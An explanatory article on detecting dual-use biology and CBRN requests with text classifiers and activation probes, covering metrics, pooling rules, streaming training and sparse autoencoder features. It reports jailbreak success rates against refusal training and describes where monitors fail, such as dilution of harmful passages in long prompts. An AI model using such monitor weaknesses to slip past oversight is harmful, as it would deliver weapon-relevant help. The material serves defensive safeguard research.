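# Detecting dual-use biology requests from a language model's internal activations

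## What is a dual-use biology request, and what can a monitor read?

A dual-use biology request is a question or task given to an AI system whose answer could serve medicine or teaching but could also help someone make a biological weapon. Companies that build large language models, which power chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, try to withhold dangerous help without turning away the far larger number of people who ask about biology for ordinary reasons. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run monitors, which are programs that score a conversation for signs of harm and can block a reply. One kind of monitor reads the text of the conversation. Another, called an activation probe, reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes that text. Reading these numbers takes little extra computation because the model has already produced them, but it is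 harder to establish whether a probe catches as much harm as a monitor that reads the text.

### Why the topic does not settle the intent

The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page of the US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, gives the narrow 2012 federal definition of "dual use research of concern" as life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 version of the policy. AI developers use "dual-use" more loosely. In August 2026, the support site of Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as examples of dual-use biology. These fields cover much of what professional biologists do.

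Harmless cases show the overlap clearly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites botulinum toxin, which several nations pursued as a weapon and doctors now use in tiny doses to treat migraine. A student, a vaccine developer and a would-be attacker could all use the same words to ask how a virus enters a cell.

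A monitor that flags the topic will therefore flag all three. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) add that the risk depends on the user's identity, intent, expertise and access to laboratory tools and materials. Little of this appears reliably in a chat. Stated intent is also of limited help. Anthropic observes that openly malicious users tend to be unsophisticated, while capable ones make their requests look like ordinary research. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

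This limits every monitor that sees only the conversation, including one that reads activations. If two people send a model exactly the same text, the model computes the same activations for both, apart from rounding differences. A probe may detect something about the content that a text classifier misses, but it cannot detect a motive that left no trace in the text. So developers choose which kinds of content to block and accept that they will block some legitimate requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. Checking who is asking requires other measures, such as manual vetting of organisations that need fewer restrictions.

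### Why refusal training is not enough

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for paying special attention to biology among the many kinds of harm that language models can assist with. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered some of the material barriers to an attack. Companies usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the label CBRN. Much of the evidence on monitors concerns CBRN as a whole or one of its other categories.

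Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline, but it is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5,681 jailbreak attempts built around ten chemical-weapons questions. The model blocked 14% of them with refusal training alone, and the system blocked 95% with text classifiers added. The researchers had first discarded any prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the 86% that got past refusal training is a success rate for working attacks. Plain questions would get through much less often.

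A second comparison from the same paper covered CBRN questions generally, using prompts that people had written during paid attempts to break an earlier system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training. This starting figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. About 14% still succeeded against a model trained to refuse. A classifier on the prompts cut that to 2%, and adding one on the responses cut it to 0.5%.

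Developers do not need a monitor to stop every answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make meaningful progress toward a weapon. Anthropic is therefore most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on most questions in a domain and still yield accurate, detailed answers. It runs one set of classifiers in real time and a more compute-intensive set afterwards, when they no longer delay the reply. Anthropic acknowledges that this plan protects less well against misuse that needs only one or two answers.

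Keeping the monitor separate from the model also has practical advantages. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust a classifier to fix a newly found vulnerability within one to ten days. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that building the same robustness into the main model risks side effects on its other abilities and makes vulnerabilities harder to patch.

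### Four places to look

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the flu vaccine changes every year. Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, computing a list of numbers for each token at every layer. These lists are the activations. They depend on context, so by the later layers the numbers for "changes" reflect that the sentence is about a flu vaccine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, or about 188,000 numbers per token in total.

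Once the model has read the question, it uses the activations at the last position to choose the first token of its answer. It adds that token to the text, computes activations for it in turn, chooses the next one, and carries on until the answer is complete. A monitor can look at four points along the way:

1. the text of the prompt, before the model starts;
2. the activations while the model reads the prompt;
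3. the activations while the model writes its response;
4. the text of the response, either as it grows or once it is finished.

Text classifiers work at points 1 and 4, and probes work at points 2 and 3. An exchange classifier is a text classifier that judges the response together with the prompt that led to it. Both text classifiers and probes can monitor either the prompt or the response. The probes that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built read only prompts, partly because prompts make up most of the tokens a system processes, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues run theirs on the response as well. The choice between prompt and response is separate from the choice between text and activations, so an experiment that compares a prompt-only probe with a response classifier changes both at once.

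Text classifiers and activation probes are more alike than they sound, because a modern text classifier is usually a language model with activations of its own. The response classifier that Sharma and colleagues built, for example, computes its score with a linear layer on those activations. The difference is that a text classifier runs a second model over the conversation, while a probe uses the activations of the model that is already answering and adds little more computation than a weighted sum.

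### The text baseline: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, are a text-only system that the company later tried to improve using probes. They start from a written policy, the "constitution", which lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain language. The chemical-weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted content, the classifiers learn to refuse too much.

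Sharma and colleagues then had language models write the training data. A model without refusal training produced questions across the policy's categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers also translated and paraphrased this material, recast it in the style of known jailbreaks and generated new attacks automatically. They mixed in ordinary harmless text and fine-tuned two language models on the result.

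The input classifier evaluates the whole prompt. The output classifier is a streaming monitor that reads only the response. At every token, it estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops generating if the estimate crosses a set threshold. Early in training, the researchers score the classifier on its estimate at each token separately. They gradually shift to scoring it on the highest estimate so far, because in use a single crossing ends the response.

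How well it worked depends on the version, and people tend to confuse them. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype for bounties of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten CBRN questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, a rate too high for any company to accept.

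The usable figures come from a later version than the prototype that the 405 people attacked, and it covered only chemical weapons, not biology. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from real traffic. That is about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite these results as 23% extra compute and a 0.38% refusal rate when they introduce their own system, which uses less compute. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader CBRN policy, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the 0.38-point increase for chemical weapons alone.

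### Counting catches and false alarms

A monitor scores each request and flags those that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

Take an invented batch of 100,100 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and one monitor at three thresholds:

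| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 100,000) | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 10,000 | 95% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Middle | 80 | 1,000 | 80% | 1% | 7.4% |
| High | 60 | 100 | 60% | 0.1% | 37.5% |

At the low threshold the monitor detects harmful requests very well, but the last column shows that more than 99 of every 100 flags fall on harmless people. Even a 1% false-positive rate means blocking a thousand harmless people to catch 80 harmful requests. Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of harmful requests than this example, which makes the problem worse. Performance at very low false-positive rates therefore matters most. A monitor that detects well only when it flags one harmless request in ten is useless for blocking, even if its average performance is good.

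Real traffic is also unlabeled, so developers can measure the share of it that a monitor flags (the flag rate) but can't tell exactly which flags are mistakes. When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate is a rough upper bound on the false-positive rate.

Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance across all thresholds with one number, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots detection rate against false-positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A perfect monitor gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC gives little weight to the low false-positive rates that developers care about. Rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so if two monitors differed only in this range, with one catching every harmful case and the other catching none,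 their AUROCs would differ by 0.001.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, whose experiments concern biological weapons, use log-space AUROC instead. They plot the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and measure the area only between 0.1% and 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Joining the points in the table gives the invented monitor an ordinary AUROC of about 0.96 and a log-space AUROC of about 0.79. A perfect monitor would get a log-space AUROC of 1 and a coin flip about 0.02, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

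The researchers found the detection rate at a single low false-positive rate too noisy to use as a measure. With 2,000 harmless test cases, a false-positive rate of 0.1% depends on just two of them. A deployed system still needs an operating point, and developers usually choose it by fixing the false-positive rate first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, for instance, set the monitors in their probe experiments to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how many CBRN attacks got through.

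## How does a probe turn activations into a decision?

The simplest probe computes its score as a weighted sum of activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a diagnostic tool. If a simple classifier can recover information from a layer's activations, the layer must hold that information in an accessible form. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues, researchers have since adapted probes into safety monitors. The calculation for each token has hardly changed. Developers differ mostly in how they combine thousands of token scores into one decision and how they train a probe without labels for individual tokens.

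### Scoring one token

Call the list of activations for one token x. A linear probe has one weight, w, for each number in the list, plus a constant, b. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds everything up. The total is the logit, z:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The logit can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, σ, converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

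A logit of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.9 and a logit of −2.2 becomes 0.1. Suppose the list had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.2, 0.4 and −2 and a constant of −0.5. The logit would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the score would be 0.62. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Developers train the probe's weights on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. They usually measure error with binary cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the probe's score. A harmful example adds 0.02 to the error if it scores 0.98 and 3.9 if it scores 0.02, so confident mistakes add the most. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their biology probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons.

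Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 into a text classifier, ran it on their CBRN training exchanges and trained the probe to reproduce its scores. Training the probe on yes-or-no labels instead worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve the probe. A probe trained this way learns the same written policy from the same synthetic data as the text classifiers, so it will probably share any gaps in the policy or the data.

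A weighted sum can detect only distinctions that lie along a single direction in the activations. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, therefore put a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, between the activations and the final sum. The extra flexibility makes training less predictable, because probes that differ only in their random starting weights can perform quite differently, so the researchers train many and keep one that does well on separate validation data. They also used AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for discovering algorithms, to search for new probe designs, and it found one that outperformed their baselines.

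### Combining many tokens into one verdict

Averaging a probe's token scores to get one verdict can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose a probe gives five tokens the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so that only the middle looks harmful. The mean is 0.42. If another 95 harmless tokens follow, each scoring 0.1, the mean falls to 0.116, even though the suspicious passage hasn't changed.

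Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had this problem with long prompts, and their mean probe did worse than the smallest text classifier they tested. They average the activations before computing the score, which amounts to averaging the logits. In the example, this would give 0.39 for the short text and 0.11 for the long one, so the dilution is just as bad.

Their remedy was an exponential moving average (EMA), which gives recent tokens more weight than older ones. It starts at zero and updates at each token:

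Eₜ = α × pₜ + (1 − α) × Eₜ₋₁

With the weight α set to 0.5, which worked best in the researchers' early experiments, the EMA after each of the five tokens is 0.05, 0.125, 0.513, 0.656 and 0.378. The final score is the highest of these, 0.656. The next 95 tokens pull the EMA down towards 0.1, but the final score stays at 0.656. The researchers trained the probe on means and used the EMA only when scoring new prompts, so they did not have to train a new probe.

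A suffix probe relies on the language model to combine information from across the prompt. The developers append a question asking whether the input contains harmful biological information, and the probe reads only the activations at the last token of that question. By then the model has processed both the prompt and the question, so those activations should contain the relevant information. The suffix probe performed about as well as the EMA probe, but it requires the model to process the extra text. The method suits prompts better than responses, since a streaming monitor would have to append the question again at every check.

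Other rules also average over tokens but give some tokens more weight. A softmax probe weights each token in proportion to eᶻ, the exponential of its logit, and averages the logits with those weights. In the example, the token scoring 0.9 gets 67% of the weight and the one scoring 0.8 gets 30%, and the pooled score is 0.86. This resists dilution better than a plain mean, but the 95 extra tokens still lower the score to 0.51 together, even though each gets very little weight.

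An attention probe learns the weights separately from the scores. It has a query vector, q, which determines how much each token counts, and a value vector, v, which determines what the token contributes. If yₜ stands for the activations of token t after the MLP, the result is:

Σ exp(q·yₜ) × (v·yₜ) / Σ exp(q·yₜ)

Such a probe can have several query-value pairs, called heads, and it adds up their results. Updating the probe as a response grows takes little computation, even though every new token changes every weight. The probe only has to keep the top and bottom of the fraction as running totals and add each new token's term to both, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

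They nevertheless found that attention probes triggered too often on long texts. Instead of averaging, their MultiMax probe takes each head's highest value of v·yₜ in the text and adds these maxima together. Adding harmless text can't lower a maximum, but it can raise one, so one odd token in a long, innocent conversation may be enough to trigger a false alarm.

To compute the maximum of rolling means, the probe takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but a single token has less influence.

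The table compares the main rules on three texts: the five-token passage, the same passage followed by 95 harmless tokens, and a harmless text with one misleading spike (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Because two of the texts have only five tokens, the rolling means here are plain averages of three tokens.

| Rule | Passage alone | Passage plus 95 tokens | Single spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
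| Softmax-weighted mean | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Peak EMA (weight 0.5) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the EMA and the rolling means flag the harmful passage at both text lengths and do not flag the harmless spike. The maximum flags everything. The softmax-weighted mean flags the spike and misses the harmful passage in the longer text. These numbers are invented to show how the rules work, and in practice training would fit a probe's weights to whichever rule it uses.

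On real biology data, the ranking depends heavily on the test. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared pooling rules on open-weight models. With Google's Gemma 2, the mean probe's log-space AUROC was above 95% for separating red-team attacks from ordinary chat, but only 26% when the harmless conversations were also about biology. With Meta's Llama 3.1, the rolling-means probe fell from 93% to 20% on the same two tests. A pooling rule that reliably separates attacks from everyday conversation may therefore be useless for separating harmful biology questions from harmless ones.

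### Scoring an answer before it is finished

A streaming monitor has to score every token without seeing what comes next, but in *Constitutional Classifiers++* each training exchange has only one label, which records whether it contains harmful content anywhere. Copying that label onto every token and training in the usual way would teach the probe to score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmful.

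Suppose two training exchanges begin with the same explanation of how vaccines work, but exchange A goes on to restricted content and exchange B stays harmless. The model computes the same activations over the shared opening, so the probe gives each opening token the same score, q, in both. The loss at that token is −ln q for A and −ln(1 − q) for B. The sum of these losses is smallest where its slope, −1/q + 1/(1 − q), is zero, at q = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the score of the harmless opening to 0.5.

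A score of 0.5 is a correct forecast, because half of the training exchanges with this opening turn out to be harmful. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built makes this kind of forecast. But few real users who ask how vaccines work will go on to ask for a weapon, and a useful threshold is hard to set if the monitor gives them all 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wanted the score to stay low until harmful content actually appears, so they made two changes to the training.

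The first change was to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token has a logit of 10 and the fifteen before it have −2, the average is −1.25 and the score is 0.22. That token alone would score above 0.99. Harmful content should produce high logits for many tokens in a row, so averaging ought to remove more false alarms than true ones. A window of around 16 tokens worked better in tests than shorter or longer windows.

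They also changed how much each position counts towards the loss. Each position gets a softmax weight based on its averaged logit, and the loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the cross-entropies:

wₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / Σ exp(mₛ/τ)

L = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(mₜ))

Here y is the label of the exchange (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), BCE is the binary cross-entropy, and s runs over all positions in the exchange. The temperature, τ, controls how much more weight the highest logits get. When τ is near zero, only the position with the highest logit counts, and when τ is very high, all positions count equally. The researchers set τ to 1.

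Three invented exchanges show the effect. Each has 120 positions, and every averaged logit is either −4 (confidently harmless) or +4 (confidently harmful). Real averages would move gradually between these values.

| Averaged logits | Label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positions at −4, then 20 at +4 | Harmful | 3.35 | 0.02 |
| 115 positions at −4 and 5 at +4 | Harmless | 0.18 | 3.99 |
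| All 120 positions at −4 | Harmful | 4.02 | 4.02 |

The top row shows the scores the researchers want from a probe, low through the harmless opening and high once the harm begins. With equal weights, training would penalise these scores heavily, because 100 of the 120 positions don't match the label. With softmax weights, each position at −4 gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of a position at +4. The entire opening gets 0.17% of the weight, so its mismatch with the label adds almost nothing to the penalty.

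In the middle row, a short false alarm interrupts a harmless exchange. With equal weights, the 115 correct positions far outweigh the five wrong ones. Softmax puts 99% of the weight on those five, which makes the loss more than twenty times higher. This matches how the monitor is used, since a single crossing of the threshold stops the response. The bottom row shows why a probe cannot do well by scoring everything as harmless. The weights always add up to 1, so if every position in a harmful exchange has the same low score, they all contribute equally to the loss and it stays high.

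The weights have to be based on the signed logit, not its absolute value. Otherwise a logit of −4 in the opening would get as much weight as a logit of +4, and training would penalise the harmless opening again.

When the probe is running, it uses an exponential moving average (EMA) instead of the 16-token average, for convenience. An EMA stores only one number between tokens, whereas a sliding window stores the last 16 scores. The researchers did not try training with the EMA.

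They tested the two changes on about 7,000 CBRN exchanges written by red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. A probe with neither change missed the largest share of attacks. Each change helped on its own, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than the training schedule that Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier. A possible reason is that scoring only the highest estimate sends the training signal through one position at a time.

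He et al. argue that softmax weighting lets a few high-scoring windows dominate, so a probe can learn to react to alarming vocabulary instead of harmful intent. They instead train the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, which makes it harder for one technical term to determine the result.

### Which activations to read

A probe can read one of the model's layers or all of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list per token. This version let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. Storing and reloading so many numbers during training took longer than computing them again, so the researchers ran the model inside the training loop.

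Other developers use probes that read only one layer. Kramár and colleagues read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, also read one layer, after trying three candidates for each probe design. Both teams process the activations with a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, which may make up for some of what the other layers would add. There is good evidence that reading every layer helps linear probes on one Claude model, but the benefit may not carry over to more complex probes.

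A probe's designer must also choose where within a layer to read. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. Most earlier probes read the residual stream. He and colleagues compared it with the separate outputs of the attention and MLP blocks on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, three open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

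The best alternative to the residual stream always outperformed it, but which alternative was best depended on the model and topic. On biology, attention activations did best for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with log-space AUROCs 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points above the residual stream. For Qwen3, MLP activations did best, 3.6 points above it. On chemical weapons, MLP activations did best for all three models, by 6.6 to 12 points.

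The chemistry result is clear, but the biology gains are small. He and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 2.8 points between training runs in one of their chemistry experiments, so a 1.5-point advantage could be partly due to chance. Their summary that the residual stream consistently underperforms is also a little too strong. In biology on Llama 3.1, attention activations beat MLP activations by 3.5 points but the residual stream by only 1.5, so the residual stream came second. A developer building a biology probe should test all three on their model.

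Reading the attention and MLP outputs separately may give a probe information that it can't recover from the residual stream. A probe that reads the residual stream at every layer could subtract one layer's total from the next, but this would give only the sum of what the two blocks added. Training may also fail to find the subtraction.

### Probes with memory

An EMA with a weight of 0.5 has a very short memory. Each token's influence halves at every step, so after ten more tokens it is less than a thousandth of its initial value. The language model's attention partly makes up for this by bringing earlier context into each activation. But a probe with a longer memory might do better in a long session where the user states a goal early on and the model carries it out thousands of tokens later.

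A recurrent probe carries a small set of numbers, the state, from token to token and updates it as the conversation goes on. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built such a probe to detect cyber misuse of their language model, Beam. At each token, the probe takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's layers, reduces them to 64 features and uses those to update a state of 128 numbers. A weighted sum of the state, passed through a sigmoid, gives the score. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, more than 90% of which are used in the reduction to 64 features.

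The updating part is a minGRU, a simplified form of a long-established recurrent network. Each number in the state follows a rule that closely resembles the EMA:

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + gₜ × cₜ

Here h is the state, c is a candidate value computed from the current token, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. An EMA fixes the gate in advance, at 0.5 in the earlier example, while a minGRU computes it from each token, separately for each number in the state. With training, the gate can stay near 0 through pages of routine text, preserving the state, and rise toward 1 when something relevant appears. The computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the conversation.

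Alfano and colleagues compared this design with five others. They divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and measured how well each probe separated harmful chunks from harmless ones. Their metric is the area under the ROC curve up to a 10% false-positive rate, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The minGRU probe scored 0.884, and an MLP probe without memory scored 0.835. An attention probe similar to those of Google and OpenAI scored 0.786, perhaps because it averages over the whole conversation so far, so its output changes slowly when a harmless reply follows a harmful request.

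The gaps were much smaller when the probes only had to detect whether a conversation contained harm anywhere. The minGRU probe scored 0.950, the MLP probe 0.939 and the attention probe 0.930, so memory mainly helped to locate the harm. The kind of memory made little difference, since three other designs, including one with full attention over the whole conversation, scored within 0.013 of minGRU on chunks. Memory also needed a lot of training data to help. The minGRU and MLP probes performed about equally with 10,000 labelled chunks, and minGRU outperformed MLP as the number approached a million.

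Kelp, a streaming safeguard that Li and colleagues published in 2025, already used a similar recurrent mechanism. The larger change in the Reflection AI work is probably in the labels.

### Labels on parts of a conversation

The softmax-weighted loss helps a probe learn from a label that covers too much text. Alfano and colleagues reduced the problem by labelling each chunk. They say that Anthropic and OpenAI train their probes with one label per conversation turn, and Google with one label per conversation. A probe trained on labels that broad cannot learn to raise its score for a harmful request and lower it again when the model refuses.

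A language model produced the labels. It divided each conversation into chunks and worked through a fixed set of policy questions about each one, taking into account what came before. When an answer was uncertain, it moved on to more specific questions or followed both possibilities, and if these led to different conclusions, the chunk got no label. Unlabelled chunks still provided context in training but did not count towards the loss. This process yielded just over a million labelled chunks from about 52,000 conversations. Within each chunk, training used a version of the softmax-weighted loss, because even a harmful chunk may open with harmless words.

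To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers trained three pairs of minGRU probes. The probes in each pair differed only in that one learned from chunk labels and the other from a single label per conversation. On harmful requests, the probes trained on chunk labels scored between 0.889 and 0.900, compared with 0.596 to 0.654 for the others. On harmful replies and actions by the model, they scored between 0.843 and 0.863, compared with 0.614 to 0.624. The probes trained on conversation labels were therefore not far above guessing at locating the harm within a conversation.

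When judging whole conversations, however, probes with conversation labels scored higher (0.950 to 0.960) than those with chunk labels (0.939 to 0.947). A developer who only wants to pick out conversations for later review may therefore do slightly better with conversation labels, which also take less work to produce. Chunk labels are needed if the developer wants to interrupt a harmful answer but let a refusal through.

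Even with chunk labels, the probe locates harmful content only approximately. The test set contained 2,828 conversations with harmful chunks. At a threshold chosen to flag 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data, the probe's first alert fell within the first harmful chunk in 56% of these test conversations, earlier in 10%, and later in 28%. It gave no alert in the remaining 6%. A late alert can still stop the rest of the harmful content, but the user will already have received some of it.

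Some of the probe's apparent errors come from the labels. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of chunks in conversations that were harmless throughout. When the researchers read the flagged chunks from harmful conversations, many appeared to contain harmful content that the labelling model had missed. Biology may be harder to label, because a single step in a laboratory procedure often looks the same whatever its purpose. Alfano and colleagues expect that extending their approach to biological weapons will require separate training data, policies and evaluations.

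## Do features from sparse autoencoders make better monitors than plain probes?

A plain probe produces a score but no explanation. Each number in a model's activations usually helps to represent many unrelated concepts, so the probe's weights on those numbers are hard to interpret. If the probe flags a vaccine researcher's question, nobody can tell from the weights whether it reacted to a dangerous request or merely to the word "pathogen". A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into features that people can often interpret, and a classifier can use those features instead. Anthropic researchers tried this on biological-weapons prompts in 2024 with some success, but most later comparisons, on other topics, have favoured plain probes.

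### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations for one token, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, z. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = f(Wx + b)

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training sets the numbers in W and b, and f sets most of the strengths to zero. Each d is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as x, that represents one feature. Most versions also add a constant when rebuilding x. Suppose a token's activations are (3, 1, 2), and the SAE has one feature with the list (1, 0, 1) and another with (1, 1, 0). Twice the first list plus the second equals (3, 1, 2), so the SAE can describe the token with strengths of 2 and 1 for these features and zero for all the others.

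A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to reconstruct activations accurately using few active features. Researchers hope the features will come to represent things that recur in text, such as a topic, a language or a style of writing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) showed that the method works on a production-scale model by extracting interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model read them.

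To build a monitor, developers run labelled prompts through the model and the SAE. They often record each feature's highest strength in the prompt (max-pooling) and keep the features whose average differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fit a weighted sum of those features, as for a plain probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues kept either 16 or 128 features in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

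Each feature contributes its strength times its weight to the classifier's score. If a "dangerous pathogens" feature has strength 3 and weight 0.5, and an "exam questions" feature has strength 2 and weight −1, they contribute 1.5 and −2. A reviewer can see that the exam wording outweighed the subject, and a developer can consider whether that was right. Researchers also hoped that a classifier with a few meaningful inputs would learn fewer spurious patterns from its training data and so work better on new prompts.

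### The test on biological weapons

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, tested these hopes using only harmful and harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and one set they call "human". The activations came from the middle layer of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million features. The researchers included extra biology text in the SAEs' training data to help the SAEs learn finer distinctions in the subject.

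With max-pooling, features matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human set, raw activations from Sonnet did slightly better than features, and reading only the last token beat max-pooling in the smaller model. Max-pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt, so the classifier may have fitted quirks of the synthetic prompts. The human set probably matters more for a monitor, since it should be closer to what real users write.

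Features did best on synthetic prompts that the researchers had either encoded or translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew. On these prompts, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. That gap is sizeable, but AUROC is a poor measure of performance at low false-positive rates.

The features also exposed a flaw in the training data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to formatting instructions, which have nothing to do with danger. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of that activity came from harmless prompts. Removing the feature and retraining made the classifier worse on most synthetic sets but made no real difference on the human set. The raw-activation classifier had learned the same cue, but inspecting its largest weights revealed only much weaker cues.

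Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They also warned that features add considerable complexity and that raw activations may be better when performance matters most.

### Larger tests and stronger baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, which ranged from grammar to newspaper headlines but did not include biological weapons. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, as a developer would, and checked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the final result. They chose an SAE classifier for 14 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered average performance. SAEs also did not help on average when the researchers cut the training data, made one class rare or corrupted some of the labels.

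The choice of baseline explains some of the earlier optimism. SAE classifiers that read only the last token beat the plain methods on 2.2% of tasks. On a sample of 60 tasks, max-pooling the features raised this to 19.6%, but the plain methods still read only the last token. When the plain methods included an attention probe, which uses the whole text, the SAE classifiers won on only 8.7%. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled both the features and the raw activations. Max-pooling works poorly on raw activations because a peak in a single raw value has no particular meaning. A better plain probe might have matched their features on biology too, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

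In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied a task closer to misuse monitoring. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, then tested them on different datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. A plain linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features could fit the training prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

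One reason is that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. When Smith and colleagues trained a plain probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its performance on new data fell by 0.04 to 0.05 because the SAE had discarded information the probe needed. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

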